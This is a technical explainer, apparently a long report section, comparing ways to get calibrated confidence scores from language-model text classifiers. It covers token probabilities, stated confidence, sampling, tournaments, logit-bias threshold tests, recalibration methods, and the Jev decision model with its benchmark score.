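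The theory predicts this failure. A model that has to work out an answer can't tell in advance what that answer will be, so pretraining has no easy way to correct the probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated. Reasoning may harm calibration less in simple classification, where the model can often predict its answer, but these experiments covered only maths and trivia.

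### Scores stuck near 0 and 1

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve maths problems, then asked each model whether its own solution was correct and read a score from the "YES" and "NO" tokens. Depending on the model and problem set, 68% to 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The models were judging complete solutions rather than classifying texts, and Gulati and Wunder don't attribute the extreme scores to reasoning.

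They also report no measure of calibration, but one of their results rules out that the scores were calibrated. On the harder problem set, 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions were wrong, and 68% of its scores were near one end of the scale. If those extreme scores had been calibrated, at least 98% of them would have been high for a right solution or low for a wrong one, and the AUROC for separating right solutions from wrong ones would have been above 0.9 instead of 0.70.

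Thresholds are hard to use when most of a model's scores are close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B answer trivia questions and look up documents whenever its confidence in its own answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from under 2% to 84%. If a moderation team's model had scores like those before fine-tuning, moving the cut-off for human review from 0.5 to 0.8 would change almost nothing.

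Small differences between scores near 0 or 1 still carry information. For Qwen2.5 7B on the easier maths problems, the full scores separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdicts. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 correspond to odds of about a thousand to one and a hundred thousand to one, but both round to 1.00 at two decimals, so it is better to store log-probabilities at full precision.

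## Can stated confidence or repeated sampling replace token probabilities?

Most of the newest commercial models don't return log-probabilities, so users usually ask the model how confident it is instead, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods are easy to use, but they separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do.

### Which models return token probabilities

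Users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the logit of every token, but commercial interfaces provide less. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though only some models support it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers must leave this setting out for the current models.

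Reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some token probabilities with reasoning switched off, though requests for two or more candidates per position often failed. One error message they quote is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Reasoning can't be switched off this way in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI tells developers who used "none" or "minimal" to choose "low" instead. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user, who wanted a confidence score for classification, reports that these models returned an empty list whenever the interface enforced JSON output.

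Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash returns token probabilities, and Google's tutorial *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to use them. According to LangChain, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, users can request 1 to 20 candidates per position. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models returned no probabilities, and was told that this was intended for the whole 3.X series. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* said the preview versions had returned them until the feature stopped working one day.

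Some interfaces accept a request for token probabilities but ignore it. xAI's *Inference API* lists this behaviour for Grok 4.20 and newer models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the same happens when software written for OpenAI's models uses Anthropic's compatible interface to reach Claude. A program should therefore check that the response contains the probabilities.

### Asking the model how sure it is

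Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model writes in its output. For example, a model prompted for a label and a percentage might output "spam" and "90%". The prompt can also use a verbal scale instead of a percentage. Cook and Song used five steps, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", and converted them to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

The model can state its confidence before or after the label. If the label comes first, the model can take it into account when rating its confidence. In Cook and Song's tests, putting the label first raised the average AUROC, which measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.618 to 0.658 with percentages and from 0.606 to 0.636 with the verbal scale.

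A model's written confidence can leave out much of the information in its token probabilities. Suppose a model would write "95%" with probability 0.5, "80%" with probability 0.3 and "60%" with probability 0.2. It is usually set to write the most likely of these, "95%", although their weighted average is about 84%. The model may also be biased towards some numbers, much as it is towards some label words.

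Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, measured this loss within one model. They had Qwen3 32B judge whether actions proposed by other models, such as software calls or blocks of code, were correct. Using the same prompt content, they took its confidence either from a number it wrote between 0 and 100 or from the token probabilities of its verdict. AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher with the token probabilities than with the written number on five of six datasets. The same model produced both measures, so the written number must have left out information.

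### Counting how often repeated answers agree

A model that samples its answers at random can give different labels to the same text. If seven of ten runs return "spam", the label is "spam" and the confidence is 0.7. This method needs no special access, but it takes ten times as many runs, and newer OpenAI models require a separate request for each run.

Ten samples give confidence only in steps of 0.1, and chance adds further error. If the model's probability of answering "spam" is 0.7, the share in ten samples typically misses it by about 0.14. The winning label's share is also too high on average when the model is undecided. With two equally likely labels, one usually leads by chance, and its share of ten samples averages 0.62 instead of 0.5.

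The sampling temperature adds a distortion of its own. The software divides all logits by the temperature T before it applies the softmax, which for two single-token labels changes the odds to

odds(T) = odds^(1/T)

At T = 1, the samples follow the model's probabilities. T = 0.5, the setting Cook and Song used, squares the odds, so a probability of 0.9 goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 81 to 1. The table shows the resulting share of "spam" answers and the chance that all ten samples are "spam".

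| Model's probability of "spam" | Share of "spam" at T = 0.5 | All ten agree at T = 1 | All ten agree at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 3% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 35% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 90% | 99.9% |

A user who knows the temperature can partly undo this distortion. Eight "spam" answers out of ten at T = 0.5 give odds of 4. Taking the square root gives odds of 2, or a probability of about 0.67. But ten out of ten still gives a confidence of 1, whether the model's probability was 0.9 or 0.9999. Sampling at T = 1 avoids the distortion where the interface allows it, but GPT-6.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting.

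Chat models are usually overconfident, so sampling ten answers per text gives ten identical answers for most texts. For Gemma 4 31B, Cook and Song's most accurate model, sampling gave an average AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.196, almost the same as its error rate of 0.199, so nearly every answer must have had a confidence close to 1.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra found the same with two unnamed commercial models. Between 94% and 96% of the repeated software calls were identical, and agreement reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 in a family of open models whose answers varied more. Agreement may therefore be more useful for models that reason before answering, since their answers can vary more between runs.

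### Eleven models compared

A November 2026 study by Cook and Song compares these methods with token-based scores under the same conditions. It covers eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and five English datasets: claims to check against evidence (3 labels), film reviews (5), newsgroup posts (20), banking requests (77) and requests to an assistant (151). None of the models reasoned before answering.

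The table shows averages over nine models. Cook and Song left out the two small Llama models, which made many errors. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The length-normalised row uses their decision-only version, which counts only the tokens where labels diverge.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
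| None (every answer counts as certain) | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Percentage, before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Verbal scale, before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
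| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Label names, summed log-probability | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Label names, length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Letters in place of names | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

The choice of confidence method hardly affects accuracy unless letters replace the label names. The size of the drop then depends on the model. Accuracy fell by less than one point for Gemma 4 31B (from 0.801 to 0.795) but by over nine for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in that family. Letters kept nearly all of the discrimination and need only one pass, so they may be a good choice with a strong model.

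The methods differ most in AUROC. Every version of the token-based scores averaged between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for sampling and stated confidence (when models wrote full label names). The gap varies a lot between models. For Gemma 4 E4B, percentages written after the label reached 0.748 and summed log-probabilities reached 0.787. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the same methods reached 0.531 and 0.786, so its percentages contained almost no information about which answers were right.

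### Better calibrated but worse at sorting

The verbal scale has the lowest ECE in the table but one of the lower AUROCs. The spam classifier that gave every message the base rate was an extreme case of low ECE with low AUROC. If a classifier gets 72 of 100 texts right and answers "Very confident" (counted as 0.8) every time, its ECE is only 0.08, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose the same classifier uses token probabilities instead, and gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.99 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.90. It gets 54 of the 60 right and 18 of the 40. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.23, almost three times as high as with the verbal scale, but the AUROC is 0.77. The Brier score is also worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.21 for the verbal scale.

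Someone with labelled texts could replace the 0.99 with 0.90 and the 0.90 with 0.45. The order would stay the same, and the Brier score would fall to 0.15. Such a replacement can't help when every answer is rated "Very confident", because the ratings don't distinguish between the answers. Discrimination is therefore the more valuable property for anyone who can label even a small sample. A user who has no labels and needs the raw number may reasonably prefer the verbal scale.

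Some of the verbal scale's advantage may also be luck, because Cook and Song chose the percentages that the five phrases stand for. They set "Very confident" at 80%, and the models averaged 72% accuracy, so a model that nearly always picks that phrase looks well calibrated. If they had set it at 95%, the same answers would have looked overconfident, and on an easier task 80% could have been too low.

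Token-based scores can also become well calibrated by accident. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the decision-only length-normalised scores had an ECE of 0.053, the lowest among the best combinations Cook and Song highlight, and an AUROC of 0.793. Dividing by the number of tokens flattens the scores, much as a higher temperature would. Dividing by the full length of each name instead raised the model's ECE to 0.328, probably because it flattened the scores too far, but the AUROC barely changed, at 0.792.

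That model's best results are close to those of the decision model Jev 1.13.0, which had an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. Jev was more accurate than Qwen 3.5 9B (0.788 against 0.751) but slightly less accurate than Gemma 4 31B. The comparison favours the open models somewhat, because Cook and Song picked the best of more than 300 combinations of model and method using the same texts they reported results on.

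The study also used a single prompt for each method and dataset. Because changing a prompt can shift results considerably, differences of a point or two between methods mean little. The gap in AUROC between token-based scores and the substitutes is large enough, and appears in enough models, that it probably isn't due to the prompt wording. The calibration results are less conclusive. Cook and Song did not try temperature scaling, which would probably lower the ECE of the token-based scores without changing their discrimination. They also tested sampling at only one temperature, which sharpened the probabilities that sampling was supposed to estimate.

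### Ranking the texts against each other

A user who mainly wants to sort texts can avoid confidence altogether and ask the model which of two messages is more likely to be spam. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, turned the answers into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Every text starts near 1,000 points. Before a comparison, the expected chance that text A beats text B is

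E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating(B) − rating(A)) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E(A)), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the two texts have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. If A is rated 1,200 and B is rated 1,000, the formula gives A a 76% chance of winning, so A gains only 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss.

Yoon and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, on judging whether sentences were grammatical and whether clinical studies supported a claim. The AUROC in this table measures how well the ratings separate the two classes, so it isn't comparable with Cook and Song's AUROC.

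| Model and task | F1, ordinary prompt | F1, tournament | AUROC, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, grammar | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o mini, grammar | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, clinical claims | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini, clinical claims | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

Part of the F1 gain arises because Yoon and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the cut-off, the number of rounds and the way of pairing the texts, but didn't use them to tune the ordinary prompt. The AUROC figures don't depend on a cut-off, and they show that even a weak model can rank texts well. With the ordinary prompt, Llama labelled most of the unsupported clinical claims as supported, yet its ranking separated supported from unsupported claims well. Telling the models that false positives were the worse mistake had little effect on GPT-4o mini and lowered Llama's precision.

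The results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. Each round pairs every text once, so 1,000 texts need 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons. The order of the two texts in the prompt could bias each comparison.

An Elo rating measures how spam-like a text is relative to the others in the tournament, not the probability that it is spam, so 1,000 spam messages would spread out over the ratings much as a mixed set would. A moderation team can use the ranking to decide which messages to read first, but they need some labelled examples to choose a cutoff between spam and other messages.

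### Testing a hidden probability with a token bias

Some interfaces hide token probabilities but let the user add a number to a chosen token's logit. OpenAI's reference page describes such a setting, called logit_bias, with values from −100 to 100. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a hidden probability is above a threshold.

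If the model always writes its likeliest token, it answers "Yes" when "Yes" has a higher logit than "No". To test whether the score for "Yes" is at least t, the user adds this bias to the logit of "Yes":

bias = −ln(t / (1 − t))

In the earlier spam example, "Yes" has a logit of 7.2 and "No" a logit of 5.0, which gives a score of 0.9. To test a threshold of 0.8, the user adds a bias of −1.39 to the "Yes" logit, which lowers it to 5.81. The model still answers "Yes", so the score is at least 0.8. For a threshold of 0.95, the bias is −2.94, which lowers the "Yes" logit to 4.26 and changes the answer to "No". The user then knows that the score is between 0.8 and 0.95 without seeing a probability.

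A filter that deletes messages scoring above 0.95 needs only one such test per message. Repeated tests can locate the score itself if each new threshold halves the remaining interval. Ten tests narrow the score to an interval about 0.001 wide, whereas ten random samples can estimate it only in steps of 0.1.

Plaud and colleagues ask what one test per text can reveal about the classifier as a whole, given correct labels. The Brier score turns out to be easy to estimate. The user draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each message, runs the test, and records a penalty:

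- 2 × (1 − t) if the message is spam but its score is below t
- 2 × t if the message is not spam but its score is at least t
- 0 otherwise

A spam message with a hidden score of 0.9 gets a penalty only if t is above 0.9. Its average penalty over all possible thresholds is 0.01, which equals (1 − 0.9)². The average penalty over many messages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. With 1,000 messages, the random thresholds add at most 0.018 to the standard error if the scores themselves would have given a very precise estimate.

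Calibration error is harder, because it depends on which bin each score falls into, and one test can't locate a score between two edges. Plaud and colleagues therefore give different thresholds to different groups of texts. For a bin with midpoint m, and with y = 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, they compute

gap = average of (y − m) over one group, counting only scores above the lower edge − the same average over another group, counting only scores above the upper edge

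Texts outside the counted range contribute zero to each average. Texts above the bin's upper edge appear in both averages and cancel, apart from random variation, so the difference reflects only the texts inside the bin. Summing the absolute gaps across all bins gives the calibration error.

As an example, consider the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 and two groups of 1,000 messages. In the first group, 500 messages score above 0.6 and 420 of these are spam, so the average is (420 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.070. In the second, 300 score above 0.8 and 285 of these are spam, which gives 0.075. The gap is −0.005, so the roughly 200 messages in the bin are spam slightly less often than their scores imply. But chance alone would typically move the gap by about 0.01, which is twice its size.

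The estimate therefore improves slowly. Under Plaud and colleagues' error bounds, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many texts, compared with 32 times when the scores are visible. When labelled texts are limited, the Brier score is the better measure to estimate this way.

The method works only if the two label words are single tokens, the model chooses between only those two, and it always picks the likelier one. These requirements rule out many current commercial models. Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores the bias, and GPT-6.2 reasons before it answers and offers no temperature setting that would remove the randomness. A bias on "Yes" could also alter the reasoning wherever that word occurs.

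### Asking a second model

If the classifier's probabilities are unavailable, another model can read the text and the label and estimate whether the label is right. *Proxy Confidence* uses an open model that was not trained to do this. The paper's simplest score works like P(True), except that the open model judges the classifier's answer instead of its own. Another score sums the log-probabilities that the open model assigns to the classifier's exact output.

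On 139 hard programming problems, a large open model judged whether a commercial model's solutions were right. Its verdicts separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the commercial model's own stated confidence. With the smaller Qwen3 32B as the judge, the average gain across five other datasets was only 0.022. Zhao, Pandey and Misra attribute the large gain to code being easier to judge than to write. Text classification lacks this advantage, because deciding whether "spam" is the right label for a message is the same task as labelling it.

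Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a language model's answer is right. They trained it on answers that seven models gave to questions from 20 benchmarks, with each answer marked right or wrong. Its input is the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave the answer. On 1,953 held-out answers, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence and 0.532 for a language model used as a judge without such training. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models not used in training.

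A predictor could get a good AUROC on such a mixture just by learning which benchmarks are hard and which models are weak. Removing the benchmark and model names did lower the AUROC, to 0.813. But Pinocchio also ranked right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions where the models disagreed, so it must be using the answers as well. Most of these questions test knowledge, mathematics or image understanding, and it is unknown how well the results carry over to text classification.

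Neither system measures the first model's uncertainty. An untrained second model's score reflects its own uncertainty. If the classifier gives "spam" and "not spam" equal probability for a charity's newsletter, but the second model gives "spam" a probability near 1, the score for "spam" will be high. It will also be high when both models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on similar text. Pinocchio's score is closer to an estimate of how often similar answers in its training data were right. That estimate may not hold for a new model. For four open models not in its training data, Pinocchio's ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30, though its AUROC stayed around 0.8.

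A second model's opinion can still help a user find wrong labels, even if it reflects that model's uncertainty rather than the first model's. But a second model good enough to judge the labels could also assign them, and if it is an open model, it returns token probabilities for every category. The user could have both models classify each text and send the texts on which they disagree to a person.

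## Can labelled data or special training turn scores into probabilities?

With a few hundred labelled texts, a user can measure how often answers with a given score are right and replace the score with that frequency. The corrections for label bias and order bias can't do this, because they don't involve checking scores against correct labels. Several rules exist for replacing the scores, and they differ in which errors they can correct and how many labelled texts they need. Developers can also train a model to return better probabilities, as the makers of decision models say they have done.

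### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax:

score(y) = exp(z(y) / T) / Σ exp(z(y′) / T)

Here z(y) is the logit of category y's label word, and the sum runs over all the categories y′. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose the logit of "spam" is 9 higher than the logit of "not spam". The ordinary softmax then gives spam a score of 0.9999. At a temperature of 6, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and the score falls to 0.82.

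The user chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled texts. If every answer had a logit difference of 9 and 80% of the answers were right, the best T would be 6.5, because dividing 9 by 6.5 gives 1.39, which is ln(0.8 / 0.2). In practice the differences vary from text to text, so a program searches for the best T. Guo and colleagues popularized this method in 2017, after finding that the neural networks of the time were overconfident.

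Temperature scaling works well when a model is overconfident by a similar degree everywhere. It never changes which label scores highest, so it can't improve accuracy, and with two categories it can't move a score across 0.5. If messages that score 0.7 for spam are spam only 30% of the time, even a very high temperature lowers their score only to just above 0.5.

A single temperature also can't treat categories differently. The earlier classifier was always 0.9 confident, but it was right on 80% of its "spam" answers and all of its "not spam" answers. Because it was right 90% of the time overall, its best temperature is 1, which leaves its scores unchanged.

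### Adding an offset for each category

That kind of error needs a separate adjustment for each category:

score(y) = exp(a × z(y) + c(y)) / Σ exp(a × z(y′) + c(y′))

The scale a plays the role of 1/T, and the offset c(y) shifts the score of category y by the same amount on every text. Only the differences between offsets matter, so one offset can stay at zero. With K categories, this leaves K − 1 offsets and the scale to fit, or K numbers in all.

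Suppose the "not spam" answers above are right 98% of the time instead of always. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit difference of 2.2 in favour of the chosen label, so the fit has to turn +2.2 ("spam" answers) into ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and −2.2 ("not spam" answers) into ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89. A scale of 1.2 and an offset of −1.25 for spam do this, giving the two groups spam scores of 0.80 and 0.02. The fit can also change the label, as when a message that scored 0.7 for spam now scores 0.44.

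The corrections for label bias are special cases of this formula, in which the scale is 1 and the offset comes from placeholders or average scores. With labelled data, the user can fit the offset directly. However, *RBCorr*, which also shifts each answer's score by a fixed amount, usually helped much less when its offsets were reused with another dataset, model or prompt, so a user who changes any of these should fit the offsets again.

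### Isotonic regression

Both formulas assume that the error has a simple shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. For a two-category task, it looks for the function g that minimises

Σ (g(s(i)) − y(i))², with g(s) ≤ g(s′) whenever s ≤ s′

where s(i) is the spam score of text i, and y(i) is 1 if the text is spam and 0 if it isn't. The solution is a staircase. Suppose a user labels ten messages at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and finds 3, 5, 4 and 8 spam messages. The share of spam rises with the score except between 0.7 and 0.8, where it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The method merges those two groups, which together contain 9 spam messages out of 20, and gives both a probability of 0.45. The four scores become 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.80.

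This flexibility has drawbacks. If the twelve highest-scoring labelled messages are all spam, the fitted probability of spam at those scores is 1, and a single legitimate message that later scores in that range makes the log loss infinite. Merging also gives the same probability to texts that had different scores. With more than two categories, users generally fit one staircase per category against all the others and rescale the results to add up to 1.

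| Method | Numbers fitted for K categories | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | Overconfidence that all categories share | Wrong labels, or a preference for a category |
| Scale and offsets | K | The same, plus a fixed preference for a category | Scores that are right at some levels and wrong at others |
| Isotonic regression | One staircase per category | Any error that leaves the order of the scores right | A wrong order |

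None of these methods can separate two texts with the same scores, so they can't recover the differences that an interface removes by rounding its scores, as Jev's does.

### How many labels are enough?

If 40 labelled answers have similar scores and 32 of them are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063

or about 6 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 answers, and reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600.

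This uncertainty also affects whatever the user fits. In the example where every answer has a logit difference of 9, an accuracy of 80% gives a temperature of 6.5, but 74% would give 8.6 and 86% would give 5.0. Temperature scaling still uses labels efficiently, because every labelled text helps to determine the same number, whereas isotonic regression estimates each part of the scale from the texts that score there. With 20 categories, 40 labels provide only two texts per category on average, which is too few to fit an offset for each category.

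The labelled texts should be a random sample of the texts to be classified. If the user picks clear examples by hand, the model will be more accurate on them than on the rest, and the recalibrated scores will be too high. Checking the recalibrated scores requires more labelled texts, separate from those used for fitting. Isotonic regression always looks perfectly calibrated on the texts it was fitted to, because each fitted probability is the share of spam in its own group.

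Labels from other tasks are a poor substitute for labels from the target task. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of questions and measured calibration on six other public datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.109 to 0.096 for Qwen3.5-4B but rose from 0.065 to 0.089 for Qwen3.6-27B.

### When the base rate changes

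Recalibrated scores are right only for collections like the labelled sample. If half of the labelled messages were spam but only a tenth of next month's messages are, the spam scores will be too high. Saerens and colleagues published the standard correction in 2002:

corrected(y) = [p(y) × new(y) / old(y)] / Σ [p(y′) × new(y′) / old(y′)]

Here p(y) is the calibrated score, old(y) is the category's base rate in the labelled sample, and new(y) is its base rate in the new texts. A message with a spam score of 0.99 gets 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.198 for spam and 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.018 for not spam. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a spam score of 0.92. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.5. With two categories, the correction subtracts the same amount, here 2.2, from every message's log-odds of spam, so it changes only the offset and the user can keep the fitted scale.

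The correction assumes that only the proportions of the categories change, not the kind of text within each category. For example, spam can become rarer, but new spam must still resemble the old spam.

As an example of this assumption failing, suppose an inbox used to receive 100 spam messages and 900 legitimate ones. Of the 100 messages that looked like receipts, two were spam, so such messages correctly scored 0.02. A new campaign then adds 800 fake receipts. The base rate rises from 10% to 50%, and the correction raises the score of every receipt to 0.16. But 802 of the 900 receipts are now spam, so the right score is 0.89. The correction also raises messages that resemble older kinds of spam from 0.9 to 0.99, although they are no more likely to be spam than before. Both scores are wrong because the correction applies the increase in spam to all messages, when only fake receipts became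 more common.

If the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues' method can also estimate it from unlabelled texts. The user corrects every score using a guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose a classifier was calibrated on messages that were half spam, and it gives every message a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. In an inbox that is 10% spam, it will give 18% of the messages a score of 0.9. Starting from the old base rate of 50%, the estimate falls to 24%, then 16%, then 13%, and eventually settles at 10%.

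Batch calibration can't estimate the base rate, because it can't tell a biased model from a collection where some categories are more common than others. Here the labelled sample has already removed the bias, so a change in the average score can count as evidence about the base rate. This only works if the scores were calibrated on the old texts and the kind of text within each category hasn't changed.

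### Why fine-tuning needs a separate calibration step

A user with thousands of labels may prefer to train the model itself. Training with log loss should reward accurate probabilities, but the model can overfit the limited set of training texts. Suppose it already labels every training text correctly. Raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 then lowers its average loss on those texts from 0.010 to 0.001. If it is right on only 90% of new texts, the same change raises its average loss on them from 0.47 to 0.69, even though its predicted labels stay the same.

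Estienne and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning improved a model's decisions but overfitted its probabilities, so they added a calibration stage. Such a stage needs labelled texts that the fine-tuning didn't use, because the model is nearly always right on the texts it was fine-tuned on, and its extreme confidence looks justified there.

Geuter and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Gemma 4 31B on a large mixture of classification questions. Its accuracy score kept rising until step 2,400, but its calibration score peaked at step 1,500 and then fell. The decline remained after rescaling, even though they fitted new temperatures at every stage.

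The choice of training texts also matters. Li and Wagle fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B only on sorting requests by what the user wants. The model improved at that task but answered "yes" too often on others. On the 231 public JevBench questions, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9% and its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134. Adding reasoning tasks and long documents to the training texts removed most of the damage.

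Fine-tuning sometimes improves calibration. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, it greatly reduced the overconfidence of Qwen3 4B. In Li and Wagle's tests, fine-tuning on a broad mixture of data lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.278 to 0.118. A badly calibrated model has more room to improve, but fine-tuning can easily worsen calibration that was good to begin with.

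### What TypeSafe says about Jev

Decision models are meant to spare users the work of labelling data. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the first well-known decision model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, on September 14, 2026. According to the announcement, Jev has a new architecture, computes all its answers in parallel, and was trained with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). TypeSafe says that every answer comes with a calibrated probability.

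The announcement explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes discrimination, a much weaker property than calibration. A model that was right on 60% of the answers it scored 0.9 and 70% of those it scored 0.99 would have this property and still be badly overconfident.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights or its training recipe, so outsiders can't tell what RLCD rewards. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to push scores to the extremes. If the reward were 1 minus the squared difference between the score and the outcome, a model would earn the highest average reward by reporting the true frequency, which would also give it the best average Brier score.

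Geuter and colleagues tried a different reward as their closest equivalent to RLCD. The model could decline to answer and get 0. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong one cost r. If the model's best answer has probability p, answering earns more than declining when

p − r × (1 − p) > 0, so when p > r / (1 + r)

With r = 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75. Training a small output layer on top of an unchanged Qwen3.5-4B with this reward and log loss combined gave an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 78.5% for log loss alone. The combination had a lower ECE before temperature scaling (0.076 against 0.092) but not after it (0.094 against 0.092). None of the other training objectives tested did meaningfully better after scaling either.

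This experiment suggests that a single fitted temperature may provide much of the benefit of a calibration objective. It doesn't show that RLCD is unnecessary, because it changed only the output layer and the reward was a guess.

Jev's measured calibration depends on the task. Geuter and colleagues found a good average ECE of 0.066 on the six public datasets, but Iqbal and colleagues reported that only two-thirds of Jev's most confident answers on hate speech were right. Scores can be badly wrong on one category even when the average ECE over several datasets is low.

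### How the Capability score works

Most comparisons of decision models use the Capability score from JevBench's public leaderboard. It is the average of a score for accuracy, called Intelligence, and a score for calibration:

Capability = (I + C) / 2

I = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

C = 100 × (1 − ECE / 0.5)

Suppose a model answers questions with four options, is right 79% of the time and has an ECE of 0.06. Chance is 25%, so I = 100 × (0.79 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 72. C is 88, and Capability is 80. The full score also gives more weight to harder questions and adds a measure of distance for questions with ordered answers, such as ratings.

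Capability is the average of Intelligence and calibration. A model that picks one of four options at random and always reports a confidence of 0.25 has an Intelligence of 0 but perfect calibration, so its Capability on such questions is 50. A score of 64 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. A model can also make up for wrong answers with better-calibrated confidence, since lowering ECE by 0.01 raises Capability as much as raising accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on four-option questions.

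### Matching Jev without training

Geuter and colleagues asked whether rescaling their scores alone would let ordinary chat models match Jev. They labelled each option with a letter, read the letters' token probabilities after one forward pass, and fitted a separate temperature for each type of question. Their test, OpenDecisions, has 2,352 questions on tasks that include choosing the right team for a request, applying written rules and rating urgency.

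Temperature scaling raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 72.9 to 79.6. Jev scored 80.1, but the half-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The fitted temperatures were 6.0 for multiple-choice questions and 7.2 for yes-or-no questions, so the model had been extremely overconfident. On the hard multiple-choice questions, its calibration score rose from 58.6 to 84.0, equivalent to a drop in ECE from about 0.21 to 0.08.

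The temperatures did not help on every kind of question. The model had answered all 160 negation questions correctly, and lowering its confidence reduced its Capability on them from 100 to 94.3. On 35 questions whose answer probabilities were known exactly, Capability fell from 76.3 to 52.5. A temperature that suits the average question will be too high for some kinds of question and too low for others.

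Rescaling also changed the ratings, because JevBench uses the average of the rating levels, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely level. Suppose a model rates a message on a scale from 0 to 4 and gives level 4 a probability close to 1. After rescaling, it might give level 4 a probability of 0.6 and each of the other levels 0.1. Level 4 is still the most likely, but the average falls from nearly 4 to 3. On rating questions, rescaling lowered Gemma's accuracy score from 64.5 to 54.1.

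A user is better off rescaling the scores of an overconfident tuned model than switching to a better-calibrated base version that makes many more mistakes. With the same plain prompt, the tuned Gemma 4 31B's average confidence was 15 points above its accuracy, while the base version's was 2 points below its own. But the base version was right much less often, so its Capability was 64.0, compared with 78.9 for the tuned version.

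### What further training added

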